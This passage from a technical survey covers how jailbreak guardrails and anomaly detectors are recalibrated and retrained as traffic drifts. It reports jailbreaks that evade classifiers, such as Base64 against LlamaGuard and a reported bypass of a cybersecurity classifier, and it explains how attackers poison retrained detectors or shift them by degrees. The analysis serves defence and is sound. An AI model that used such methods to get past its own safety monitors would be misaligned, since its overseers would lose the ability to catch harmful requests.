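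### Treating unfamiliar prompts as attacks

Language-model products often have a guardrail, a separate classifier that checks each prompt before the main model answers it. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) first tested an existing guardrail, LlamaGuard-8B, on 100 harmful requests. It blocked 72% of them in plain English, but 50%, 20% and 12% when the researchers disguised the same requests with three jailbreak methods. The lowest figure was for Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits.

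AdaptiveGuard, a replacement guardrail, is a small classifier built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It labels each prompt safe or unsafe and measures the Mahalanobis distance from the prompt's internal representation to the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in its training data. If the smaller distance exceeds a threshold, AdaptiveGuard treats the prompt as unfamiliar and updates itself using that prompt. The update uses LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights, to limit how much the guardrail forgets.

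In a test with ten jailbreak methods, AdaptiveGuard flagged about 96% of the 1,050 jailbreaks as unfamiliar. For each method, the researchers then updated it on flagged jailbreaks one at a time and measured how many of 50 others it blocked. The share it blocked peaked after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard updated the same way. Jailbreaks that disguise the words themselves took the most updates, up to 38. When one copy of AdaptiveGuard was trained on all ten methods in turn, it blocked 100% of the test jailbreaks from each. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that it retains what it learned from earlier attacks, but they describe testing it on each method after that method's updates, not retesting it on earlier methods at the end.

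The jailbreaks in this experiment were also easy to recognize as unfamiliar. AdaptiveGuard had trained on 17,176 other jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar prompts. Its ordinary training prompts were all under 100 characters, to match the short questions that customers ask a toll-road company's chatbot. Many jailbreak templates are much longer, so AdaptiveGuard may have detected some of them by length alone. It might also flag a customer's message as unfamiliar if the message included a long invoice.

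Judged by F1 alone, the updates seem to have had little effect on AdaptiveGuard's accuracy on ordinary prompts. On 954 such prompts, 640 of them unsafe, its score was 85% after the updates and had varied by no more than 0.4 points along the way. Updating all the weights instead of using LoRA gave a score of 80%. If F1 treats unsafe prompts as the class to detect, the baseline for both scores is also 80%, because a guardrail that blocked every prompt would score that much when two thirds of the prompts are unsafe. The fully updated version blocked 100% of jailbreaks, so it may have learned to block nearly everything. Confirming this would require the false positive rate on the 314 safe prompts, which can't be determined from F1 alone.

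AdaptiveGuard is at real risk of learning to block everything, because every example used to update it was an attack. The researchers knew the correct labels because they had made the jailbreaks themselves, but a deployed guardrail would not have these labels. The reported precision of 96.8% implies that AdaptiveGuard also flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%, as unfamiliar. At that rate, the earlier stream of a million benign prompts and 1,000 jailbreaks would yield about 35,000 unfamiliar benign prompts and 955 unfamiliar jailbreaks. If the guardrail were trained to block all of them, about 36 of every 37 training examples would be benign prompts mislabelled as attacks.

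Weekly self-labelling mostly makes the opposite error, labelling missed jailbreaks as benign. Both methods depend on accurate labels, so for AdaptiveGuard a person or a slower, more reliable system has to judge the flagged prompts before training.

### Users or attackers

A detector of change cannot supply those labels. At any time, the distribution of incoming prompts is a mixture:

q(x) = (1 − π) · b(x) + π · a(x)

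where b is the distribution of benign prompts, a is the distribution of attacks and π is the share of attacks. An operator without labels sees only q, and q changes if b, a or π does.

In the worked example, benign prompts have a mean score of 1.0 and jailbreaks a mean of 1.9. If a tenth of benign prompts come from a new use with a mean of 1.6, the mean of the whole stream rises by 0.06. It rises by the same amount if benign use stays the same but jailbreaks grow to 6.7% of traffic. The detector needs to learn that the new prompts are normal in the first case and that they are attacks in the second. A finer test would distinguish the two streams by the shapes of their score distributions, but identifying which one contains the attacks would require some assumption about what attacks look like.

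Harmless changes in the data can trigger drift alarms even when nobody is attacking. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) points out that standard drift tests react to minor differences that do not hurt a model's predictions. It proposes testing whether the new data are substantively worse than the reference data by comparing how many outliers each contains. This would avoid many unnecessary alarms, but a new group of legitimate users can also produce plenty of outliers, which the test would count as a change for the worse.

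### Testing a whole batch

Some attacks are too ordinary to stand out individually. To detect them, *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares the protected model's hidden states (its internal activations) for a batch of incoming prompts with those for an attack-free reference set. The test is calibrated, meaning it controls how often it raises an alarm when the two sets come from the same distribution.

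Pooling helps because small differences add up. Suppose attacks make up a share π of the batch and score d benign standard deviations above the benign mean. They move the batch mean by πd standard deviations. To detect a move of that size four times out of five, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a simple test of the mean needs roughly

n ≈ (2.49 / (π · d))²

prompts. Take a technique whose scores average 1.3, with the same spread as other jailbreaks. The usual threshold of 1.465 misses 71% of these attacks, since they are only 1.5 standard deviations above the benign mean. If they make up 5% of traffic, a batch of about 1,100 prompts is enough to reveal them. At 1% the batch must contain about 27,500 prompts, and at one in a thousand about 2.7 million. With batches that large, tiny changes among ordinary users would set off the test first.

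The ICML test searches the hidden states for features on which the batch and the reference differ, which can make d much larger than it is for the one fixed score in this simple version. On a set of jailbreaks against Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard tests of the same type. It also returns the features that revealed the attacks, so an analyst can start by examining those.

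These features do not prove malice, because benign prompts fell into the same two groups as the jailbreaks, direct requests and requests wrapped in elaborate framing. As with the guarantees for single thresholds, the guaranteed false-alarm rate no longer holds when benign traffic drifts, so a wave of new users can trigger the test just as an attack can. A batch alarm is a reason to collect labels, but the operator still has to find the prompts responsible.

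### Labels after the alarm

Sandoval and Topcu (2026) built a procedure around that step in *Regime-Conditional Verification*. An alarm triggers an audit, in which a sample of recent traffic is labeled. The operator uses the labels to repair a small add-on to the guardrail and retrains the guardrail itself only if the repair fails.

The add-on consists of two linear classifiers, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" verdicts. Each uses the guardrail's internal state to estimate the probability that a verdict is wrong under the operator's policy. When that probability exceeds one half, the add-on reverses the verdict. The estimates also serve as a drift signal. More suspected errors among "safe" verdicts suggest that harmful content is getting through, while more among "unsafe" verdicts suggest that the guardrail is blocking harmless content. This partly distinguishes attackers from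 users, but the classifiers are trained on older labels, so their estimates can become inaccurate as traffic changes.

Sandoval and Topcu simulated drift by adding one harm category at a time to traffic checked by Llama-Guard-3. The added category's share rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. By then some 7,300 items had passed since the rise began, about 420 of them from the new category. An attack that stayed at one prompt in a thousand would be far below the shares this experiment tested. In two further campaigns, made of harmless items that the guardrail wrongly blocked, the alarm always came from the "unsafe" side.

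The monitor also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without drift. A standard statistical test on the guardrail's own scores detected all 100 campaigns slightly later, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in those 90 runs. For detection alone, the simpler test looks at least as good. The add-on's advantage is that the operator can repair it with few resources.

Repair succeeded in 79 of 100 episodes, using a median of 600 labels and at most 1,500. At a minute each, 600 labels would take a person ten hours, though a language model supplied them in the experiment. A repair counted as a success even if the share of unsafe items caught was up to five percentage points below its pre-drift level and the share of safe items blocked was up to five points above. Only 44 of the 79 repairs improved the share of unsafe items caught, and the median change was 1.4 points, smaller than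 the measurement error. Some alarms probably concerned drift that had done little damage.

A monitor that updates its baseline after every campaign gradually becomes harder to trigger. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences of campaigns, adding each repaired category to the monitor's baseline of normal traffic. In the longest sequence, attack material eventually made up more than half of the baseline. Two sequences ended because a new campaign, the fourth in one and the fifth in the other, raised no alarm.

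They tried full retraining once, in an episode where 3,720 labels had not produced an acceptable repair. Retraining raised the guardrail's detection rate for unsafe items by 6.3 percentage points. In four of five runs, however, the retrained guardrail blocked too many harmless items until they refitted the add-on. Retraining had changed the guardrail's internal state, so everything that used that state needed adjusting.

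### How companies update deployed classifiers

Security companies also have to adjust thresholds with every release, because retraining changes what a raw score means. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method from Cisco AI Defense, whose customers set their own thresholds on a detector's score. Without it, a customer's old threshold might block ten times as many harmless inputs after an update. The method uses benign traffic alone to convert each new model's raw scores to a fixed scale, where 0.3 always corresponds to a false positive rate of 1%, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%.

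The conversion takes a lot of data. To estimate a false positive rate p to within a relative error r, Berlin recommends about

n ≈ 4 / (r² · p)

benign samples. For a rate of 0.1%, give or take a quarter, that is 64,000. The 2,995 samples in Deng's calculation only keep the rate from exceeding 0.1%, whereas Berlin also wants to avoid a threshold that is needlessly strict and misses attacks.

In a test on credit-card fraud, false positive rates on fresh transactions were within 2.3% of their targets, which ranged from 10% down to 0.1%. The test used one model and one random split of the data, so it did not cover a series of retrained models or a change in customers. Berlin assumes that attacks change quickly while benign traffic stays comparatively stable. Tehabsim and colleagues give reason to doubt this for chatbots, since thresholds they set on curated prompts often flagged far too many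 prompts from real users. Recalibrating at each release corrects for the new model, but users can still change between releases.

AI laboratories publish less about this work, but Anthropic described two updates in 2026. Both concerned Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9 with separate classifiers to detect dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic deliberately set the decision boundary to also block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin.

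The first update followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite the cybersecurity classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier within about two weeks, and it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Because the classifier was trained to stop that technique, the 99% figure is little evidence of how well it would block a new one.

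The second update moved the boundary the other way. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more benign uses, consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In testing, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic attributes the drop to the classifier better distinguishing benign from risky questions, and checked that it still generally flags the risky ones. Without miss rates from before and after the update, outsiders cannot tell how much of the 85% came from better discrimination and how much from a more permissive boundary.

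Neither account mentions a statistical drift test. An outside report prompted the first update, and the second corrected a restriction that Anthropic had known from the start was too broad. In a third post, Anthropic says that it can adjust the size of the safety margin and that the classifiers may change based on feedback and how they behave in use. The posts mention no fixed retraining schedule or target false positive rate. In both updates, people decided what the classifier should learn before retraining began, a step that AdaptiveGuard omits.

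## Moving only the threshold: online calibration and alarm budgets

An operator can also use a rule that adjusts the threshold slightly after every input. The best-known such rule keeps the long-run error rate near a target through any drift, but only if the operator learns after each decision whether it was wrong. Operators of attack detectors rarely learn this, and without labels a rule can control only the total number of alarms, not the number of false ones.

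### Why a conformal threshold works until the data drift

These rules build on the conformal p-value described earlier, (k + 1)/(m + 1), where k of the m calibration scores are at least as high as the new score. Its guarantee comes from counting the ranks a new score could have. If 99 benign calibration prompts and one new benign prompt are exchangeable, every ordering of the 100 is equally probable, so the new prompt's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. Its p-value is 0.01 only if it ranks highest, which has a probability of 1 in 100. With fewer than 99 calibration prompts, no p-value can be that low, so a detector that raises an alarm only when the p-value is 0.01 or lower would never raise one.

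Raising an alarm when the p-value is small amounts to setting the threshold at a high quantile of the calibration scores. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites a vehicle-network intrusion detector whose reconstruction-error threshold other researchers reinterpreted this way. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, by Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), also derives a bound on the false positive rate that holds for all thresholds at once, so the bound still holds if an operator looks at the scores before choosing a threshold.

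Drift breaks the symmetry between old and new prompts. When the benign mean in the worked example rises from 1.0 to 1.2, new benign prompts tend to rank near the top of the old ones instead of being equally likely to take any rank. About 9% of them get a p-value of 1% or less. The formula is still correct, but it compares the new prompts with a population they no longer come from.

If only the mix of benign inputs has changed, reweighting the calibration scores can restore the guarantee. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a method that gives each calibration example the weight

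w(x) = (density of x in current benign traffic) / (density of x in the calibration data)

Suppose a new use made up 1% of the calibration prompts and now makes up 10% of benign traffic. Reweighting the calibration set to match current traffic counts each example of the new use about ten times. In a set of 1,000 prompts, ten prompts then carry a tenth of the total weight, which makes the threshold unstable. If the calibration set contains no examples of the new use, no reweighting can represent it.

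The p-values can also show that the calibration set has become outdated. One test starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/√p after each input, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed, as they ideally are without drift, the chance that the value ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. But a run of attacks also produces small p-values, so this test, like other drift tests, has difficulty telling attackers from new users.

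### Correcting the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption of exchangeability and used past errors to correct the threshold. Their method predicts a range for an unknown quantity, such as a stock's volatility the next day, and counts an error when the true value falls outside the range. For an anomaly detector, the corresponding error is a false alarm on a benign input. The rule then works as follows:

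1. Set the working error level α₁ to the target α, for example 1%.
2. When benign input t arrives, raise an alarm if its score exceeds the (1 − αₜ) quantile of the calibration scores.
3. Find out whether this was a false alarm. Let errₜ be 1 if it was and 0 if the input passed.
4. Update the working level and return to step 2:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The step size γ controls how fast the threshold moves. With a target of 1% and a step of 0.005, a false alarm lowers the working level by 0.00495, which raises the threshold. Each benign input that passes raises the working level by 0.00005. It takes 99 passes to offset one false alarm, so the level stays steady only if about one benign input in 100 sets off an alarm.

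Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock volatility with a target error rate of 10% and a step of 0.005. They examined twelve stocks and presented results for four on which a fixed level clearly failed. For Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, the ranges from the fixed level no longer covered the actual volatility as often as intended. With the adaptive level, the two-year error rate for these four stocks varied around 10% no more than it would by chance.

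### How much the long-run bound guarantees

The paper proves that after T inputs, whatever the drift,

|error rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

The proof adds up the updates. After T inputs, the working level has moved by γ times the difference between the expected number of errors, αT, and the actual number. If the level is below 0, the detector raises no alarms and the level can only rise; if it is above 1, the detector flags everything and the level can only fall. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which limits how far the number of errors can differ from αT.

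For a 1% target, a step of 0.005 and 10,000 benign inputs, the bound is

(0.99 + 0.005) / (0.005 × 10,000) = 0.995 / 50 = 0.0199

This guarantees the false positive rate only to within about two percentage points, so the rate could be 3%, three times the target. Guaranteeing it to within 0.1 percentage points would take 199,000 benign inputs.

The bound is pessimistic because it covers the worst possible starting level. Gibbs and Candès also work through a simplified average case, where the distance between the starting level and the level that now gives the target rate replaces the 0.99. When the benign mean rises to 1.2, that distance is about 0.0096, and the error after 10,000 inputs drops to about 0.02 percentage points.

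Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, discuss a criticism by Bastani and colleagues that the average error rate may be accurate even while the working level swings from far too low to far too high, because the errors cancel. A 1% target makes such swings likely. After the benign mean rises to 1.2, the working level that gives 1% false alarms, measured against the old calibration scores, is only 0.00044. A single false alarm lowers the level by more than ten times that amount, usually to below zero. The detector then flags nothing until the level has climbed back, which takes about 55 benign inputs on average. By this rough calculation, the detector would flag nothing for more than half of the stream and would catch fewer than half of attacks. A steady threshold with the same 1% false positive rate would catch 78%.

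A smaller step reduces the swings but weakens the guarantee. With a step of 0.0001, it takes about 500,000 inputs to reach the same two-point bound. Replacing the old calibration scores with recent benign ones works better, because it brings the correct working level back to around 1%. The 2023 paper recommends updating both the scores and the model that produces them. The right step size depends on how fast the data drift, which the operator doesn't know, so the paper's method runs several copies of the rule with different step sizes and favours the ones that have recently worked best.

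### When nobody labels the alarms

The stock market's true volatility is known the next day, but a detector's operator does not automatically find out whether a flagged prompt was benign. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that existing methods for shifting data typically assume that the true label arrives at every step, but *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) lists methods that receive feedback only on some rounds about whether they made an error.

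For a detector, people could provide this feedback by checking a random sample of alarms. When attacks are rare, nearly all inputs that raise no alarm are benign, so the operator could count them as correctly passed without checking. At a false positive rate of 1%, a million benign prompts produce 10,000 false alarms, and reviewing a tenth of them at a minute each takes about 17 hours. Reviewing only a sample would make the threshold follow drift more slowly, because most false alarms would not correct it.

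The alternative is to fix the share of all inputs that raise an alarm. Such an alarm budget is easy to convert into workload. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a level of 0.001 on data sampled every ten seconds, which gives about one false alarm every three hours in normal operation.

EcoDefender (Jamshidi, Bellaïche and Wahab, 2025), a detector for traffic from connected devices, uses alarm budgets when it has no labels. It combines an autoencoder's reconstruction error with an Isolation Forest score, and the researchers ran it on Raspberry Pi computers. Before deployment, they use labelled data to choose a threshold that balances precision against the share of attacks caught. Once online, the system replaces the quantities that require labels with a fixed alert rate and quantiles of recent scores. The autoencoder and the Isolation Forest do not change after deployment.

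### The most attacks an alarm budget can catch

Let a be the share of inputs that raise an alarm and p the share that are attacks. Attacks that raise an alarm make up p × TPR of all inputs, where TPR is the share of attacks caught. They are part of the alarms, so

p × TPR ≤ a, and therefore TPR ≤ a/p

If the alarm budget is 1% of inputs and 5% of inputs are attacks, the detector can catch at most 20% of attacks, because there are five attacks for every alarm it can raise. This limit applies even if the scoring model ranks every attack above every benign input.

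When the attack rate p is below the alarm budget a, the problem is false alarms. At least a − p of all inputs are then benign but raise an alarm, so at least a fraction 1 − p/a of alarms are false. With a 1% budget and one attack per thousand inputs, at least 90% of alarms are false, however good the scoring model is.

The table applies a 1% alarm budget to the worked example, with benign scores around 1.0 and attack scores around 1.9. The last column shows how often the original threshold of 1.465 would raise an alarm if the operator did not change it. That threshold catches 93% of attacks in every row.

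| Attacks' share of traffic | Upper limit on attacks caught | Attacks caught in the example | False alarms among all alarms | Alarm rate of the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 92% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 90% | 55% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 100% | 85% | 15% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% | under 0.1% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | under 0.1% | 10.2% |

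When a wave of attacks makes up 5% of traffic, the budget raises the threshold from 1.47 to about 2.15, above most of the attack scores. Out of a million inputs, the detector then misses 40,000 of the 50,000 attacks. The fixed threshold misses fewer than 4,000, and its alarm rate rises fivefold, which would alert the operator to the wave. With the budget, the alarm rate stays at 1%, so the operator would not notice the wave from it.

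A budget is still reasonable when reviewers can handle only a fixed number of alarms. The operator could apply the budget to the review queue and keep a separate threshold for automatic blocking, so that a shortage of reviewers doesn't determine how many attacks get through.

### How little a steady alarm rate reveals

Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analysed a rule that holds the alarm rate at a without labels. Here qₜ is the threshold, eₜ is 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size in units of the score:

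qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − a)

This has the same form as the rule of Gibbs and Candès, but it counts every alarm as if it were an error. Adding up the updates over any period gives

alarms beyond the expected number = (final threshold − initial threshold) / η

With a step of 0.01, the wave of attacks in the worked example raises the threshold by 0.68, so it produces about 68 more alarms than usual, whether it lasts a day or a year. After these extra alarms, the alarm rate returns to 1% and most attacks go undetected.

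Slow changes are even less visible in the alarm rate. Atarmla simulated a fault that shifted all scores, with a target alarm rate of 10%. A sudden jump of four standard deviations briefly raised the alarm rate to 26%, while a slow rise to eight standard deviations never raised it above 14%. The simulation is closer to a machine whose readings all shift together than to a chatbot, where attacks are mixed with other traffic, but the calculation above applies to both.

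The threshold does reflect the change, so the operator should log its value. Counting alarms can also work if the operator knows how much the count normally varies. Each alarm makes the next one less likely, so the count varies much less than it would if the alarms were independent. In the worked example with a step of 0.01, the number of alarms among 100,000 inputs normally varies by about 3, compared with about 31 for independent alarms. A slow rise in the benign mean from 1.0 to 1.2 adds 20 alarms, too few for a standard statistical check to distinguish from noise. In Atarmla's simulations, checks that used the correct variation could detect drifts that were two to three times slower, with the same rate of false warnings.

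Some changes remain undetectable whatever statistic the operator uses. If a monitor must keep its false-alarm guarantee while normal scores drift in either direction at any speed up to v, it can't reliably detect a fault that raises scores at up to 2v. When normal drift lowers scores at v and a fault raises them at 2v, the observed scores rise at v, exactly as they could under normal drift alone.

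### Drift and attacks that look the same

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared two situations to prove a limit on all methods that try to estimate, without labels, how much of the traffic is hostile and adjust for it.

Suppose the target false positive rate is 1%. In one situation there are no attacks, but benign traffic has drifted so that 5.95% of it now scores above the old threshold. In the other, benign traffic is unchanged and 5% of inputs are attacks whose scores are distributed exactly like the top 1% of benign scores. The attacks, together with the 1% of benign inputs above the threshold, again make up 5.95% of traffic. Without labels, the two streams of scores are identical, so any method must treat them alike. To meet the target in the first situation, it may flag only 1% of traffic, or 17% of the inputs above the old threshold.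 In the second situation it therefore catches at most 17% of attacks. In general, for a target α and a share of attacks p,

TPR ≤ α / (p + α(1 − p))

This is slightly below the 20% from the alarm budget because benign inputs that look just like the attacks trigger some alarms. The limit applies to the worst case. Attacks that score higher than nearly all benign inputs are easier to separate, and a method can do better if it makes correct assumptions about what attacks look like.

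Balachandran also built a method that controls the false positive rate without labels. If a is the alarm rate and p is the share of inputs that are attacks, the false positive rate is at most a/(1 − p), even if every alarm is false. The method estimates an upper limit for p and sets the alarm rate low enough to keep this bound under the target. Attacks left in the recent scores usually still raise the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) also found this effect for conformal p-values.

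The experiments covered 96 combinations of models and data, including images, text and documents, with a target false positive rate of 10%. Thresholds set on training data gave an average false positive rate of 19.4% on test data. The new method kept the rate below 10% in all 1,695 cases with substantial drift, and the average was 4.2%. In the median case, it caught 67% as many outliers as a threshold set with labelled data. The median fell from 81% when outliers made up 1% of the stream to 54% when they made up 10%. Outliers never made up more than 10% of the stream in these cases, so the experiments did not include a wave of attacks larger than the alarm budget.

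### An experiment where online calibration hid a failure

A rule that receives correct labels can also hide a problem from the operator. Dubey and Huo (2026) demonstrated this in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* with a system that retrieves documents to help a language model answer questions. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, scored the ten options of multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, giving lower scores to more plausible answers. The system returned every option that scored below a threshold. The target was to leave out the correct answer at most 10% of the time.

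After 500 questions on mixed subjects, the stream switched to a single subject. The researchers compared a fixed threshold with one that online calibration adjusted using the correct answers.

| Questions after the switch | Correct answer left out, fixed threshold | Correct answer left out, online calibration |
|---|---|---|
| No change of subject | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Business | 6.7% | 9.7% |
| Computer science | 23.6% | 10.2% |
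| Philosophy | 48.6% | 10.7% |

Online calibration kept the miss rate near its target even on philosophy, where the fixed threshold left out almost half of the correct answers. But an operator who watched only the calibrated system would have seen the miss rate move from 10.1% to 10.7% and probably concluded that nothing had happened. The average number of options returned also hardly changed, from 8.84 to 8.89. With the fixed threshold, that average fell from 8.63 to 5.65, which the operator could have noticed without labels.

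A miss here means the system left out the correct answer. It rejected something it should have accepted, so the closest equivalent in a detector is a false alarm on a benign prompt, not a missed attack. The experiment is evidence that online calibration can keep false alarms near a target when labels are available, but it doesn't measure how many attacks would get through. The equivalent of letting an attack through is returning a wrong option, and the calibrated system returned almost eight of the nine wrong options per question.

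At that size, the answer sets were nearly useless. Choosing 8.89 of the ten options at random would leave out the correct answer 11.1% of the time, so the calibrated system's 10.7% was barely better than chance. Choosing 5.65 at random would leave it out 43.5% of the time, which is less often than the fixed threshold did on philosophy. The model's scores contained almost no information about which answers were right, and moving the threshold could not add any.

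Dubey and Huo themselves propose monitoring the fixed threshold's errors and raising an alarm when they exceed a certified limit. In their tests, the alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful shift, and in none of the 222 runs where the error rate stayed within the limit or nothing had changed. Runs in the same group shared questions and calibration data, so the runs are not all independent tests. The alarm uses the same labels as online calibration, so an operator who has them could use online calibration to control errors and the alarm to learn when the model needs attention.

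### Updating the model beneath the threshold

Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler (2026), in *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams*, measured the gain from updating the model as well as the threshold. Their methods predict a number, such as the pollution level in Beijing, and give a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. A threshold on the prediction error sets the width of the range. If the model is out of date, the ranges must widen to contain the true values.

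In two artificial streams, the relationship between inputs and outputs changed either abruptly or gradually. The researchers compared a linear model that weighted all past data equally with one that gave older data progressively less weight. They set the threshold from past errors, weighting them either equally or more heavily if they were recent.

| Model | Errors used for the threshold | Abrupt changes: values covered, width | Gradual change: values covered, width |
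|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Equal weights | 84.4%, 6.26 | 83.6%, 3.73 |
| Equal weights | Recent ones count more | 89.1%, 7.13 | 88.6%, 4.30 |
| Forgets old data | Recent ones count more | 90.3%, 4.20 | 89.8%, 3.36 |

Adapting only the threshold brought coverage close to the target, but after abrupt changes the ranges were 70% wider than when the model adapted too. Wide ranges correspond to a high threshold in a detector, which keeps false alarms down but misses more attacks, as recalibration did in the worked example. On electricity and pollution data, the methods that adapted only the threshold produced ranges 16% and 32% wider than a much slower reference method did. The method that adapted both the threshold and the model nearly matched the reference.

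Chrétien and colleagues call the equal-weights model "static", but it still learned from every new observation. They therefore compared weighting all data equally with giving old data less weight. They did not compare a frozen model with a retrained one, and a frozen model would probably have done worse.

They also combined the forgetting model with a step-by-step threshold rule like that of Gibbs and Candès. The combination covered 89.2% of values under gradual change but only 87.6% after abrupt changes, because the threshold needed many small steps to recover. On daily bicycle rentals, with fewer than 600 days to adapt, it covered only 77.3%. The reference method also missed its target there, at 86.7%, so the data were difficult for every method.

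Forgetting did not visibly worsen the results when the data did not drift, but these models were small. The model used on the artificial streams had four coefficients and a memory of about 111 observations, which is far too few to retrain an autoencoder. All the methods also received the true value after each prediction, whereas a detector that retrains on recent unlabelled traffic has no true labels to correct it.

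## When attackers can influence the retraining data: network and industrial detectors

To get past a static detector, an attacker has to find an input that the existing boundary lets through. If the detector is retrained, the attacker can also try to move the boundary. Inputs that the detector accepts as normal help determine what its next version will accept, so anyone who can send it inputs has some influence over that version. A self-labelling detector can corrupt itself this way through its own mistakes, and an attacker can cause the same corruption deliberately.

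Most of the evidence comes from studies of computer networks and industrial plants, where operators have retrained detectors on live data for many years. None of these studies tested poisoning on a jailbreak detector, so they apply only indirectly to chatbots.

### Hidden attacks and false alarms

Attackers poison a detector either to let a particular attack pass unnoticed later or to make the detector raise so many false alarms that its operator ignores it or turns it off. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) follows earlier work in calling the first an attack on the detector's integrity and the second an attack on its availability. Attackers can also cause false alarms without poisoning anything, by sending junk, but those alarms stop when the junk does, whereas a poisoned detector keeps raising them until someone repairs it.

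How an attacker can exploit an update rule depends on what the rule does with flagged inputs. A detector that learns only from inputs it accepted is mainly at risk of learning to accept attacks. AdaptiveGuard, the guardrail that updates itself on unfamiliar prompts, could instead learn to block ordinary users if an attacker sent it harmless but unusual prompts and nobody checked the labels. Researchers have studied how attackers evade anomaly detectors much more than how they trigger large numbers of false alarms, and the experiments below all concern evasion.

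### Extra traffic on a backbone network

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studies a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The data are from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites, and give the volume of traffic on 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 measurements per link each week.

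The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. It keeps four of these to represent normal traffic. The anomaly score measures the part of each new reading that lies outside those four directions. Farzam and colleagues' jailbreak detector, which fits a flat subspace to benign prompts, computes its score the same way.

The attacker in this experiment controlled one site and could send extra traffic from it, but could not alter the detector or anyone else's traffic. The attacker added traffic for a week, the detector was retrained on that week's data, and the denial-of-service attack came the week after. PCA fits the directions in which traffic varies most, so adding highly variable traffic along one route shifts the model towards that route and makes a later surge there look more normal.

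On clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. When extra traffic raised the average volume on the affected links by 4%, the miss rate doubled, and a 10% increase in volume raised it to 24%.

Rubinstein and colleagues also tried poisoning the detector gradually. When the volume grew by 5% a week for three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of avoiding detection. Three increases of 5% compound to about 16%, so the attacker did not necessarily use less traffic in total. But each weekly step was half the size of the 10% increase, and the detector had already been retrained on the previous step when the next one arrived. An operator who compared each week only with the week before would see 5% growth, which might well be legitimate.

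Keeping more principal components did not protect the detector. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) proposed a defence based on robust statistics, which a few extreme values cannot change much. Ordinary PCA measures variation by variance, the average squared deviation from the mean. The robust version uses the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median. The values −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 have a variance of 4 and a median absolute deviation of 2. Changing the 3 to 30 raises the variance to about 116 but leaves the median absolute deviation at 2. The new detector also sets its threshold from robust estimates, since poisoned data can distort the threshold as well as the model.

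The robust detector performed almost as well as ordinary PCA on unpoisoned data, and *ANTIDOTE* reports very large gains over PCA on poisoned data. However, robust fitting works by giving little weight to unusual minorities. This is a bigger drawback when the data drift, because a new group of legitimate users is also an unusual minority at first.

### How far an attacker can push a moving average

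Kloft and Laskov calculated the limits of poisoning for one of the simplest anomaly detectors. It stores the average c of its training data and raises an alarm when an input x lies further from c than a fixed radius r:

‖x − c‖ > r

The detector updates the average after each input it accepts, so the boundary is a sphere of constant size whose centre moves. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector and its training data and can add inputs, but cannot change or delete other people's.

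The attacker's inputs must lie inside the sphere, because the detector doesn't learn from those it rejects. With n inputs in memory, a single new one can move the centre by at most r/n. If the detector keeps all its old data, n grows and each further input counts for less. After i malicious inputs, the centre has moved by D radii, where

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

If the detector instead discards some old data whenever a new input arrives, n stays the same and the worst case is

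D = i/n

The table shows how many malicious inputs each kind of detector can withstand, starting with 1,000 inputs in memory.

| Distance the centre must move | Malicious inputs needed, old data kept | Malicious inputs needed, old data dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

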